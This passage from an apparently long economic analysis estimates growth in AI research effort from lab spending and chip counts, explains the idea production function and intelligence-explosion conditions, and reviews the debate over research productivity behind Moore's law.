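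The Anthropic row is based on press reports of projections made in December 2025, and later disclosures don't match it well. Epoch AI worked from an expected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion. With revenue of about $4.6 billion, total expenses must have been at least $12.6 billion, nearly $3 billion more than the breakdown includes. Computing's share falls to about 0.41 if this difference all went to staff, for instance as company stock, and rises to 0.71 if it all went on research compute.

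Other figures from the prospectus make the lower half of that range more likely. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, and about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for all computing in 2025 implies spending of about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is between the earlier average of about $1.5 billion a quarter and the $3.4 billion that followed. Most of the missing money therefore probably went on something other than computing.

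### The 2026 filings

Until 2026, outsiders relied mostly on leaks for figures on research spending at the American laboratories. Better information has since emerged as laboratories prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to company accounts reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news report on the audited figures, puts research and development at about $19 billion of that. If the earlier projection of $9 billion for research compute was right, computing made up a little less than half of the research budget.

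Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is dated 26 October. The company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than the drug companies Merck and Eli Lilly. In the same period it spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes, according to Sacra. If three fifths of that went to research, as in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, computing would again make up a little over half of the research budget. That share may be too high, since Anthropic now has far more customers to serve.

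Research and development spending in a company's accounts measures research effort only roughly, because it can include work on products and share awards, whose value depends on the stock price. Still, both filings suggest that computing's weight at the largest American laboratories is nearer 0.5 than 0.75. The difference has a large effect on the growth of effort only when people and computing grow at different rates. If staff double and computing quadruples, effort grows 2.8-fold with a weight of 0.5 and 3.4-fold with a weight of 0.75.

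Anthropic's total spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the total includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which can grow much faster than the research portion when a product becomes popular.

### The world's AI chips

Counting chips avoids the price problem because it measures quantity directly. Epoch AI converts chips of every make into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and the total in its database passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

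Epoch AI has published two growth rates for global AI computing capacity, which differ because they cover different periods. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the earlier rate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The October 2026 rate, which Bogaart and colleagues also give, is 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both come from the amount of computing power sold each quarter. Epoch AI now separates out 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year, so the earlier rate was a fair summary of the whole period but too high for its later part.

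Sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect only a lull between products, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That figure covers all chips sold to date, not just those sold in the latest quarter, and it is consistent with the October figure. For example, if yearly sales are 1, 6, 15, 37.5 and 94, the running total grows 2.6-fold in the last year. This is slightly faster than sales grow, because the boom of 2023 still has a small effect.

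None of this measures research directly. Leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity has been growing faster than the world total. They can do this by taking a larger share, but not indefinitely. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers. These are closer to a measure of research computing, but they still include the computing used to serve customers.

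### An estimate of growth in effort

Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs in the simplest way, by assuming that staff and experimental compute both triple each year. Research effort then triples too, whatever the weights. For compute, they used the older growth rate of the world's chips, which was 3.3-fold a year.

OpenAI's spending suggests how uncertain the growth of research effort is. Suppose staff grew 2.5-fold, computing has a weight of two thirds in effort, and the price of a calculation falls by a quarter each year. OpenAI's research compute budget grew 1.8-fold from 2024 to the projection for 2025. That would buy 2.4 times as many calculations, so effort would grow 2.4-fold. But OpenAI's spending on all computing has been growing about threefold a year. If its research compute budget had grown at that rate, it would have bought four times as many calculations, and effort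 would have grown 3.4-fold.

Neither figure includes the work of AI systems. No laboratory publishes what it spends on this work, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Work that no laboratory pays for

The cost-share rule gives no weight to what a laboratory gets for free, which is a great deal. Suppose a company draws its methods from its own 1,000 researchers and from 9,000 academics whose papers they read, with each person contributing equally. The company then triples its staff while the universities hire nobody. Measured by payroll, the company's effort has tripled, but the number of people whose work it uses has risen by only a fifth, from 10,000 to 12,000. Someone who compared the company's progress with its payroll alone would greatly overestimate any fall in research productivity.

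A company that is catching up will instead seem more productive than it is, because it can learn from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of rival models after others have paid for the failed experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a company should need fewer experiments and so devote more of its research compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, though it may also have been helped by distillation, since Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. But the share Z.ai devotes to final runs is close to OpenAI's, and with only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy what works.

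Open-source software raises the same difficulty in a milder form, because companies pay for some of the work. When a company pays engineers to write code that it gives away, their work belongs in that company's total. Volunteers' time has to be estimated, with 40 people giving one day a week counted as eight full-time workers. Openly released models are harder to account for. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as Sacra notes. Cursor's accounts would leave out whatever Moonshot spent on developing Kimi, even though Composer depends on it. An industry total would include that spending, which is a good reason to prefer one when studying how fast the best available methods improve.

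Researchers often leave the cost of paid data out of their measures of research effort. AI companies pay outside workers to write problems, solve them and grade models' answers. Epoch AI's staff counts aim to exclude part-time data contractors, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Treating data as a raw material, separate from research effort, is reasonable only if the measure of progress also excludes the benefits of data, and the usual measures of software progress include them. Counting these benefits without the cost makes research look more productive than it is.

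Where staff figures don't exist, the number of published papers is an imperfect substitute. Records of papers go back decades, but papers are an output of research, and the number per researcher can change. It rises when universities reward publication more heavily or when software makes writing easier, and it falls when companies keep their methods secret. A team of 20 that stops publishing to protect a discovery disappears from the count in the year its work becomes valuable. Counting distinct authors is somewhat better, because a person who writes five papers still counts once, but it also misses researchers whose employers don't let them publish.

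## The equation linking research effort to progress

Studies of research effort in chips, software and AI mostly rely on one equation, which economists call the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the technology level, R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant θ only sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

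growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to effort. It is below 1 if, for instance, new researchers repeat some of the others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β is 0.5, the growth rate a given team achieves halves once the technology is four times as good.

### From Romer to Jones

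The equation grew out of Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0. Romer's A was the number of existing product designs. Every researcher could study all of them, so an engineer could produce more new designs than an equally educated engineer a century earlier. Romer assumed that a researcher's output rises in exact proportion to A, which makes research productivity constant. A fixed number of researchers then raises A by the same percentage every year indefinitely. He acknowledged that endless growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities run out, and he saw no sign in recent history that they were doing so.

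Romer's version also implies that growth speeds up whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this conflicts with the record of industrialised countries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen somewhat. If growth had risen in proportion to effort, a rate of 2 percent a year would have become 46 percent.

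Jones's solution was to let β be greater than zero. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help, and the same team adds more to A each year, but the percentage growth rate of A falls. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, sets out a simple version in which λ is 1 and the long-run growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. A permanent research subsidy raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

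The two versions therefore differ most in their predictions for a field that stops adding researchers. Romer's predicts steady exponential growth, while Jones's predicts growth that slows every year but never quite stops.

In the late 1990s, several economists tried to defend the assumption of constant research productivity by proposing that a larger population develops more kinds of product. The number of researchers per product then stays the same, and each product keeps improving at a steady rate. Jones pointed out in 1998 that this works only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth speeds up with population again, and if it rises faster, research on each product dwindles. The proposal also implies that research productivity is constant within a single product line, but Bloom and colleagues found it falling at a substantial rate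 in virtually every case they examined, including chips, crops and medical treatments.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

Suppose effort and technology grow at constant rates, g_R and g_A. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln A

The left-hand side doesn't change over time, because g_A is constant. On the right, ln R rises by g_R each year and ln A rises by g_A, so their effects have to cancel:

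0 = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Rearranging gives the returns to research effort, r:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

A researcher can therefore estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and consider it good enough for rough estimates. The method assumes steady growth, so it overestimates r when progress is slowing and underestimates r when progress is speeding up.

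The estimate of r also depends on the scale used to measure A. Replacing A with its square doubles its growth rate, and so doubles r. Erdil and colleagues recommend using the equation only with a scale on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. A score that climbs by a fixed number of points a year, as the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently done, has to be converted to such a scale before it fits the equation.

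As an example, suppose research effort on a product has long grown 10 percent a year and its quality 20 percent a year, both as continuous rates, so r is 2. Then the budget freezes and effort stays where it is. With R fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises:

g_A after t years = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the time of the freeze. The table compares two fields in which r is 2 and quality starts at 1.

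| Years after the freeze | Growth, λ = 1 and β = 0.5 | Quality | Growth, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 | Quality | Quality without the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 4 | 13% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 7% | 9 | 10% | 16 | 55 |
| 30 | 5% | 16 | 8% | 39 | 403 |

Growth falls to half its old rate 1/(β × g₀) years after the freeze. Before the freeze, β × g_A equals λ × g_R, so this is the same as 1/(λ × g_R) years. The halving therefore comes sooner if λ is higher or effort had been growing faster, and its timing can't be predicted from r alone. If research effort in AI has been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a freeze would halve the growth rate in about 11 months with λ at 1, or 22 months with λ at 0.5.

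### What r does not measure

The parameter λ determines how much progress speeds up immediately when effort rises, while r determines the long-run gain. Doubling effort overnight would raise growth from 20 to 40 percent a year in the first field in the table, but only to 28 percent in the second. If effort then went back to growing 10 percent a year from its doubled level, technology in both fields would eventually be four times as good as without the doubling, because the long-run gain from doubling effort is a factor of 2^r.

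Research productivity is the growth rate divided by effort. In steady growth, the growth rate is constant while effort keeps rising, so research productivity falls at the same rate as effort grows, whatever r is. In both of these fields, research productivity was falling 10 percent a year before the freeze.

Research productivity can fall at similar rates in two cases that have very different values of r. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 6.8 percent a year for chip density and 5.1 percent a year for the US economy. Chip density grew about 35 percent a year, the continuous equivalent of Moore's law, which implies an r of around 5. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which give an r of about 0.3.

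If the first field raised effort by 10 percent for one year, growth that year would be 22 percent instead of 20, leaving the technology about 2 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Later improvements would be slightly harder to find, because the team had already made the easier ones, and half the lead would disappear within seven years. Keeping effort 10 percent higher permanently would eventually put the technology 21 percent ahead. Whether either increase is worth the money depends on what the improvement sells for, which the equation doesn't include.

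### When technology supplies its own researchers

So far people have decided how much effort to provide. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, better software would itself increase effort, because the same chips could run more or better AI researchers. In the simplest case, doubling A doubles R. Replacing R with k × A, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

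If r is greater than 1, meaning λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If r equals 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the harder problems, and growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though the workforce keeps expanding.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each later doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The infinite series of doublings takes 41 months in total, at which point the equation gives an infinite technology level, which mathematicians call a singularity. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, r is 0.5 and the first four doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months.

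The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is again 2, yet the series takes 75 months instead of 41.

The threshold for r is 1 only if doubling A also doubles research effort. If 1 percent better technology adds m percent to effort, growth speeds up when m × r is greater than 1. An r of 5 for chips therefore doesn't imply an explosion in chip technology, since denser chips have only modestly increased the supply of chip designers. Links between fields can make explosive growth more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several fields whose progress makes research in the others more productive, and to an economy that spends some of its extra output on research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing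 returns.

People could also slow the loop by assigning automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Using an r of about 1.39, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates that diverting 47 percent of the automated workforce at ten times today's capability, and 85 percent at a thousand times, would reduce explosive growth to ordinary exponential growth. Diverting a constant share would only delay the explosion.

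No real technology can become infinitely good, so the equation must fail somewhere before a singularity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accordingly say that progress accelerates only for as long as r stays above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that the choice of equation can do most of the work in predicting a singularity. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, then

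dA/dt = A × ln A

up to a constant. The percentage growth rate then rises forever, but A is finite on every date. Data from a short period could fit either equation about equally well.

### Extreme cases

The standard equation puts no limit on how much a large enough team can improve a technology in a short time. For example, if a field's 1,000 researchers improve its technology 20 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the equation implies that about 435 million researchers could double the technology level in five minutes. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, it would take about 160 trillion.

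Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, which can't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers work on it. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and probably repeat this several times.

A λ below 1 lowers the gain from each doubling of staff by the same proportion at every size, so it doesn't solve the problem. That constant proportion doesn't hold for work with steps that people must do in order. Suppose a project takes one person 100 weeks, of which 10 weeks are experiments that each depend on the last, while any number of people can share the other 90.

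| Team | Weeks needed | Average λ over the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 19 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.03 |

Growing the team from ten people to a hundred would less than double its speed, although extrapolating from λ measured as it grew from one person to ten would give about a fivefold speedup. AI research also has sequential steps, since a training run is partly a series of calculations that each need the result of an earlier one. Chan and colleagues note that runs can take three months or more. Developers may be able to avoid some of the wait by repeatedly refining an existing model, but nobody has direct evidence of how much this would help.

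The equation gives more plausible results when effort falls. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Under the equation, if a field loses nine tenths of its staff, its growth rate immediately falls to a tenth of its previous level if λ is 1, or to about a third if λ is 0.5. If staff numbers then grow 10 percent a year again, the field takes 23 years to regain its old size, and its technology ends up 23 years behind its old path.

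If λ is below 1, making researchers ten times slower would reduce progress more than having a tenth as many. A smaller team duplicates less work, so its growth rate falls by less than a factor of ten. If everyone instead works at a tenth of the speed, and experiments slow down too, the team does all the same projects, including the duplicates, but takes ten times as long. Its growth rate therefore falls to a tenth whatever λ is. The equation can't show this difference if R counts hours of work at normal speed. For the same reason, one AI system that researches ten times as fast as a person could produce more progress than ten systems working at human speed.

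### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes adding a ceiling on how much effort a field can use at once:

effective effort = the smaller of R and P

P is parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. A simulator that tests many factory layouts at once would raise P. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, also raise it. If R is below P, the standard equation applies. Above P, adding researchers has no effect until P rises.

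The effect on an explosion depends on how fast better technology raises the ceiling. Suppose P grows in proportion to A^p and AI systems do all the research, so R grows in proportion to A. If p is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and doesn't change the result. If p is between 1/r and 1, growth still speeds up, but more slowly. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and p at 0.75, the series of doublings takes 75 months instead of 41. If p equals 1/r, growth is only exponential, and if p is lower, growth slows down. The threshold has the same form as the one for diverting AI researchers to other work, because researchers whom nobody can usefully coordinate add no more to progress than those doing other work.

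An r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion in this model. Past growth rates are weak evidence about p because, in Trammell's view, parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. The ceiling could matter much more if automation increased the workforce very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the workforce 100-fold over months or years.

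The ceiling may also rise sharply when AI models replace human researchers. Trammell expects copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. Progress could also speed up without a larger workforce if each AI researcher became better at choosing experiments. But copies of one model currently tend to share the same biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

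Hardly anyone has tried to measure P. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train NanoGPT, a small language model. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would indicate the present ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the ceiling.

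## Research spending behind Moore's law

Estimating r requires growth rates for both technology and research effort, and chipmaking is one of the few industries with a long record of both. Transistor counts go back to 1971, and most of the companies that increased them reported their research budgets. Bloom and colleagues combined the two records to find out how much research Moore's law has required.

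### The study

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by the number of transistors on a computer's main processor, and assumes that this number grew at a constant 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. Any slowdown towards the end of that period would strengthen the paper's finding, because it would mean that researchers were achieving even less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. These include Intel, Samsung, Motorola and Texas Instruments, as well as once-important companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Dividing the total by the wage of skilled workers gives an effective number of researchers, which rose 18-fold in 43 years.

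It was taking 18 times as much research effort to produce the same percentage growth in transistor counts, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. If productivity had stayed constant, as in Romer's model, transistor counts would have been doubling nine times a year by 2014 instead of once every two years.

A chip company's research budget pays for more than smaller transistors, so Bloom and colleagues also tried narrower counts. They multiplied each company's budget by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, so this method leaves out nearly all of Intel's recent research. It also assumes that every patent takes the same amount of research. If a new manufacturing process costs far more per patent than a new software feature, the narrow count misses much of the research on shrinking transistors.

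A broader count includes all research spending by specialised chip companies and applies patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Two versions also halve the research spending of conglomerates and of newer companies that focus on products such as memory chips. The table also includes r, which is 35 percent divided by the growth rate of effort.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | r |
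|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and memory makers halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, with conglomerates and memory makers halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last two rows are a poor guide to the industry. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of semiconductor research in 1971, so its 347-fold rise mostly reflects the growth of a small company into a very large one. In its early years, Intel could also build on research that Fairchild and others had already funded. In the four industry-wide counts, r is between about 4.6 and 7.3.

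### How research can get harder and still pay well

From 1971 to 2014, research effort doubled about four times and transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of transistor counts, an r of 5. This is high for a field whose research productivity was halving every ten years, and it seems to contradict the study's title, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

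The two findings are compatible because a rapid fall in research productivity can result simply from rapid hiring. By one of the study's two counts, research productivity in corn breeding fell 6.2 percent a year, almost the same rate as in chips. But corn yields were growing only about 1.4 percent a year, which gives an r of about 0.2. At the r values for corn and chips, doubling research effort eventually raises corn yields by about 17 percent and transistor counts 34-fold.

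In the idea production function, β is about 0.2 for chips, 4.5 for corn and 3.4 for the US economy. These values assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, β for chips falls to about 0.15 and r stays at 5.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip companies kept expanding their research because chips are useful in so many products that demand for better ones grew very quickly. They also say that research grew faster in chips than anywhere else in the economy, but in their own data it grew faster for at least one crop. According to the magazine Asterisk's summary of the study, research on crop yields rose between 6-fold and 24-fold from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop. A 24-fold rise over 40 years is about 8 percent a year, compared with 6.8 percent for chips.

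The estimates also imply that if the chip industry stopped adding researchers, growth in transistor counts would halve in about 15 years, given a β of 0.2 and initial growth of 35 percent a year. Counts would then double every four years instead of every two.

### Whether constant percentage growth is a fair standard

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, questioned the standard used to judge that chip research had become less productive. He was responding to an early draft that put the rise in research effort at 25-fold rather than 18-fold. After 25 doublings, the next doubling takes chips from 32 million to 64 million times their original density. He saw nothing surprising in that step needing 25 times as many researchers as the first. He thought exponential growth was not the natural thing to expect just because it is easy to write down.

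*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) developed this objection in detail. Some improvements in chip design increase the number of transistors on a chip by a percentage. For example, a design that needs 10 percent fewer components per transistor lets 11 percent more transistors fit. Other improvements might add a fixed number. In 2014 the industry was adding transistors to each chip about 1.16 million times as fast as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, research productivity had therefore risen about 64,000-fold.

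The 18-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher and the 64,000-fold rise in transistors added per researcher describe the same history, and the idea production function covers both measures. If each researcher always added the same percentage, β would be 0 and the growth rate would have risen 18-fold. If each always added the same number of transistors, β would be 1 and transistor counts would have grown only as fast as effort, at 6.8 percent a year. They grew 35 percent a year, which implies a β of about 0.2. Whether ideas became "harder to find" depends on the unit, but the unit has no effect on r, which forecasters and companies setting budgets need.

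Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey and colleagues in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They had chosen exponential growth because living standards in countries such as the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They added that if a field needs exponentially growing research to improve linearly, exponential growth is clearly getting harder to achieve in that field.

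Guzey and colleagues also objected that the study was inconsistent. It measured medical progress in years of life gained because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line, but it measured crop yields in percentages even though they also rise in a straight line. This weakens the comparison between chips and corn, because the formula for r assumes steady exponential growth. It has little effect on the result for chips, which Guzey and colleagues accept as the study's one case of a technology that grew exponentially.

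### Transistors and what buyers want

Transistor counts also differ from density, although Bloom and colleagues use the terms interchangeably. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. A large Intel server chip from 2014 had 4.3 billion on 541 square millimetres. Because chips became larger as well as denser, the number of transistors grew about 34 percent a year between the two chips, while density grew only 25 percent. Dividing 25 percent by the baseline growth in effort gives an r of 3.6 for density.

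People buy processors for qualities other than transistor count, and these have improved at different rates. The science and technology blog Nintil considers transistor count the most favourable version of Moore's law, because it has kept rising exponentially while growth in other measures, such as the speed at which a chip runs a single sequence of instructions, has slowed. If research productivity has fallen even on this measure, it must have fallen further on the others, and r must be lower for them.

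The results also differ between companies. By Nintil's figures, AMD's processors improved sixfold on a common speed test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Yet AMD's annual research spending had risen only 2.4-fold from 1996 to 2015, compared with 6.7-fold at Intel. Nintil therefore suggested that Intel may have become worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. But AMD was behind Intel for most of this period and could learn from it. AMD had also stopped making its own chips, so part of the research spending behind its recovery appears in the accounts of its manufacturer, TSMC.

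Measuring progress over a longer period might give a higher r. Guzey and colleagues point out that someone studying computing a century or two ago would have measured mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and nobody could have known that transistors would replace them. Estimates based only on transistors don't measure how quickly research would improve computing if another technology took over, or how much effort it would take to find one.

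### Missing researchers, borrowed ideas and talent

Bloom and colleagues worried most about undercounting early research. To reduce this problem, they included companies that later disappeared, but they acknowledged that some undercounting might remain. If the records miss many of the people who worked on chips in 1971, effort rose less than 18-fold. The effect on r is moderate. If there were twice as many researchers in 1971 as the records show, effort rose ninefold and r is 6.9.

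Chipmakers also benefit from research they don't pay for, such as work in materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that these spillovers make chip research look more productive, so they can't explain a decline in its productivity. That is right if outside help was steady or growing. If it shrank, chip companies would have had to do more of the work themselves, and their research would seem less productive even if ideas were no harder to find. As with AI laboratories, an estimate of r based on budgets alone is too low if outside research grew more slowly than the industry's own, and too high if it grew faster.

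Guzey and colleagues tried to show that a few plausible adjustments could reverse the result:

| Adjustment | Rise in effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Exclude research outside semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Exclude semiconductor research on other products, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold | 11 |
| Allow for less talented researchers | None | No finite value |
| Allow for older, more bureaucratic companies | Fall by half | Negative |

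The evidence for these steps is uneven. The 8-fold figure is the study's own narrow count. The next step assumes, without data, that chip companies doubled the number of uses they were working on. The adjustment for talent assumes that the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent as the best people moved into software. A long-running study of mathematically gifted young Americans found that those at the very top were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those slightly below them. Guzey and colleagues turned this into a fourfold loss of ideas per person.

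Bloom and colleagues argued that dividing spending by wages already accounts for differences in talent, because a company that hires weaker researchers pays them less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than ability and that Bloom's study offers no evidence to the contrary. Their point is reasonable, though a fourfold loss across a whole industry is a lot to infer from the early careers of gifted students.

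The last adjustment differs from the others because bureaucracy reduces what a company gets from its research spending, not the amount of research it pays for. If companies always become slower as they grow, this is one reason that progress takes more and more effort, and anyone setting a budget has to allow for it. Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double transistor counts stayed constant, but their calculation shows that r could well be above 5.

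Nintil tested the data by changing the list of companies. It questioned including Broadcom and Analog Devices, which have little to do with the number of transistors on leading processors, and noted that Intel dominates the total. It then counted only TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, and the equipment makers. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015 while the skilled wage rose from $48,450 to $92,898, so the effective number of researchers grew about eightfold. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages gave almost the same result.

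Effort in Nintil's group of companies rose eightfold in 20 years, or 10.5 percent a year, which gives an r of 3.3 for transistor counts and about 2.4 for density. The study's narrow count also rose eightfold, but over 43 years, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't support Nintil's conclusion that the original result stands. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so its growth exaggerates the field's, as Intel's does from 1971. But these companies do much of the work of making transistors smaller, and their record suggests that r may be lower than 5.

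### Evidence from other companies and countries

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the study's method to Chinese and German companies outside the chip industry and also found a decline. In *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), they estimated that research productivity fell by 5.2 percent a year in Germany and 23.8 percent a year in China. At the Chinese rate, research productivity would halve every three years. It is hard to explain so fast a decline by ideas running out, but very rapid growth in research spending could produce it, by the same accounting as for chips.

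The main challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find comes from research that separates the discovery of ideas from their effect on the economy. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US companies to their patents from 1977 to 2021. Over time, companies obtained more patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research, and more of the "breakthrough" patents that later inventors build on. When a company raised its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by about 0.26 percent at the start of the period and 0.48 percent by 2016. Patents stayed as closely linked to a company's growth, but the part of growth that patents do not explain fell. Fort and colleagues therefore suspect that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding the economy back.

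Asterisk illustrates the argument with farming. Breeders might keep producing better seeds, but yields will stagnate if farmers don't know about them or don't want to risk planting them. A study that measures ideas by yields would then attribute the stagnation to the breeders. This weakness is more severe in measures of the whole economy. The productivity statistic that Bloom and colleagues use for the United States fell about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, as Guzey and colleagues note, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

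This objection is weaker for Moore's law, because a transistor count measures what engineers achieved, whether or not the chip sells. Even Asterisk, which sides with Fort and colleagues, calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence against its own view. Patents are also a flawed measure. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and a company can file more patents for legal reasons without discovering more.

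Another of their criticisms does apply to chips. Bloom and colleagues choose a separate β for each field and period, so the equation can fit any combination of growth rates. Two steady trends always give some value of r, so finding one is no evidence that the equation is correct. Research productivity might have fallen with time, for instance because companies aged, rather than because transistor counts rose. If so, growth after a freeze in effort would halve in about 10 years instead of 15. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a period in which the growth rate of effort changed.

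Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that, among US manufacturers, the gain in output from an extra dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled between the 1970s and 2018. They ask why companies would keep increasing their research budgets if research were becoming 8 to 10 percent less productive every year, as Bloom and colleagues had found for listed companies. They argue that returns have risen because research now makes competitors' products obsolete more quickly. Each success therefore lasts for less time, so companies need a higher return.

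Each further doubling of transistors could still be expensive. A chipmaker that overtakes its rival can earn a great deal from a small lead, and the rival then has to spend more to catch up. Each company's research can become more profitable while the industry pays more for the same rate of progress. An industry in which each doubling of effort goes with five doublings of transistors would also have good reason to keep spending as its market grows.

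### Spending and density since 2014

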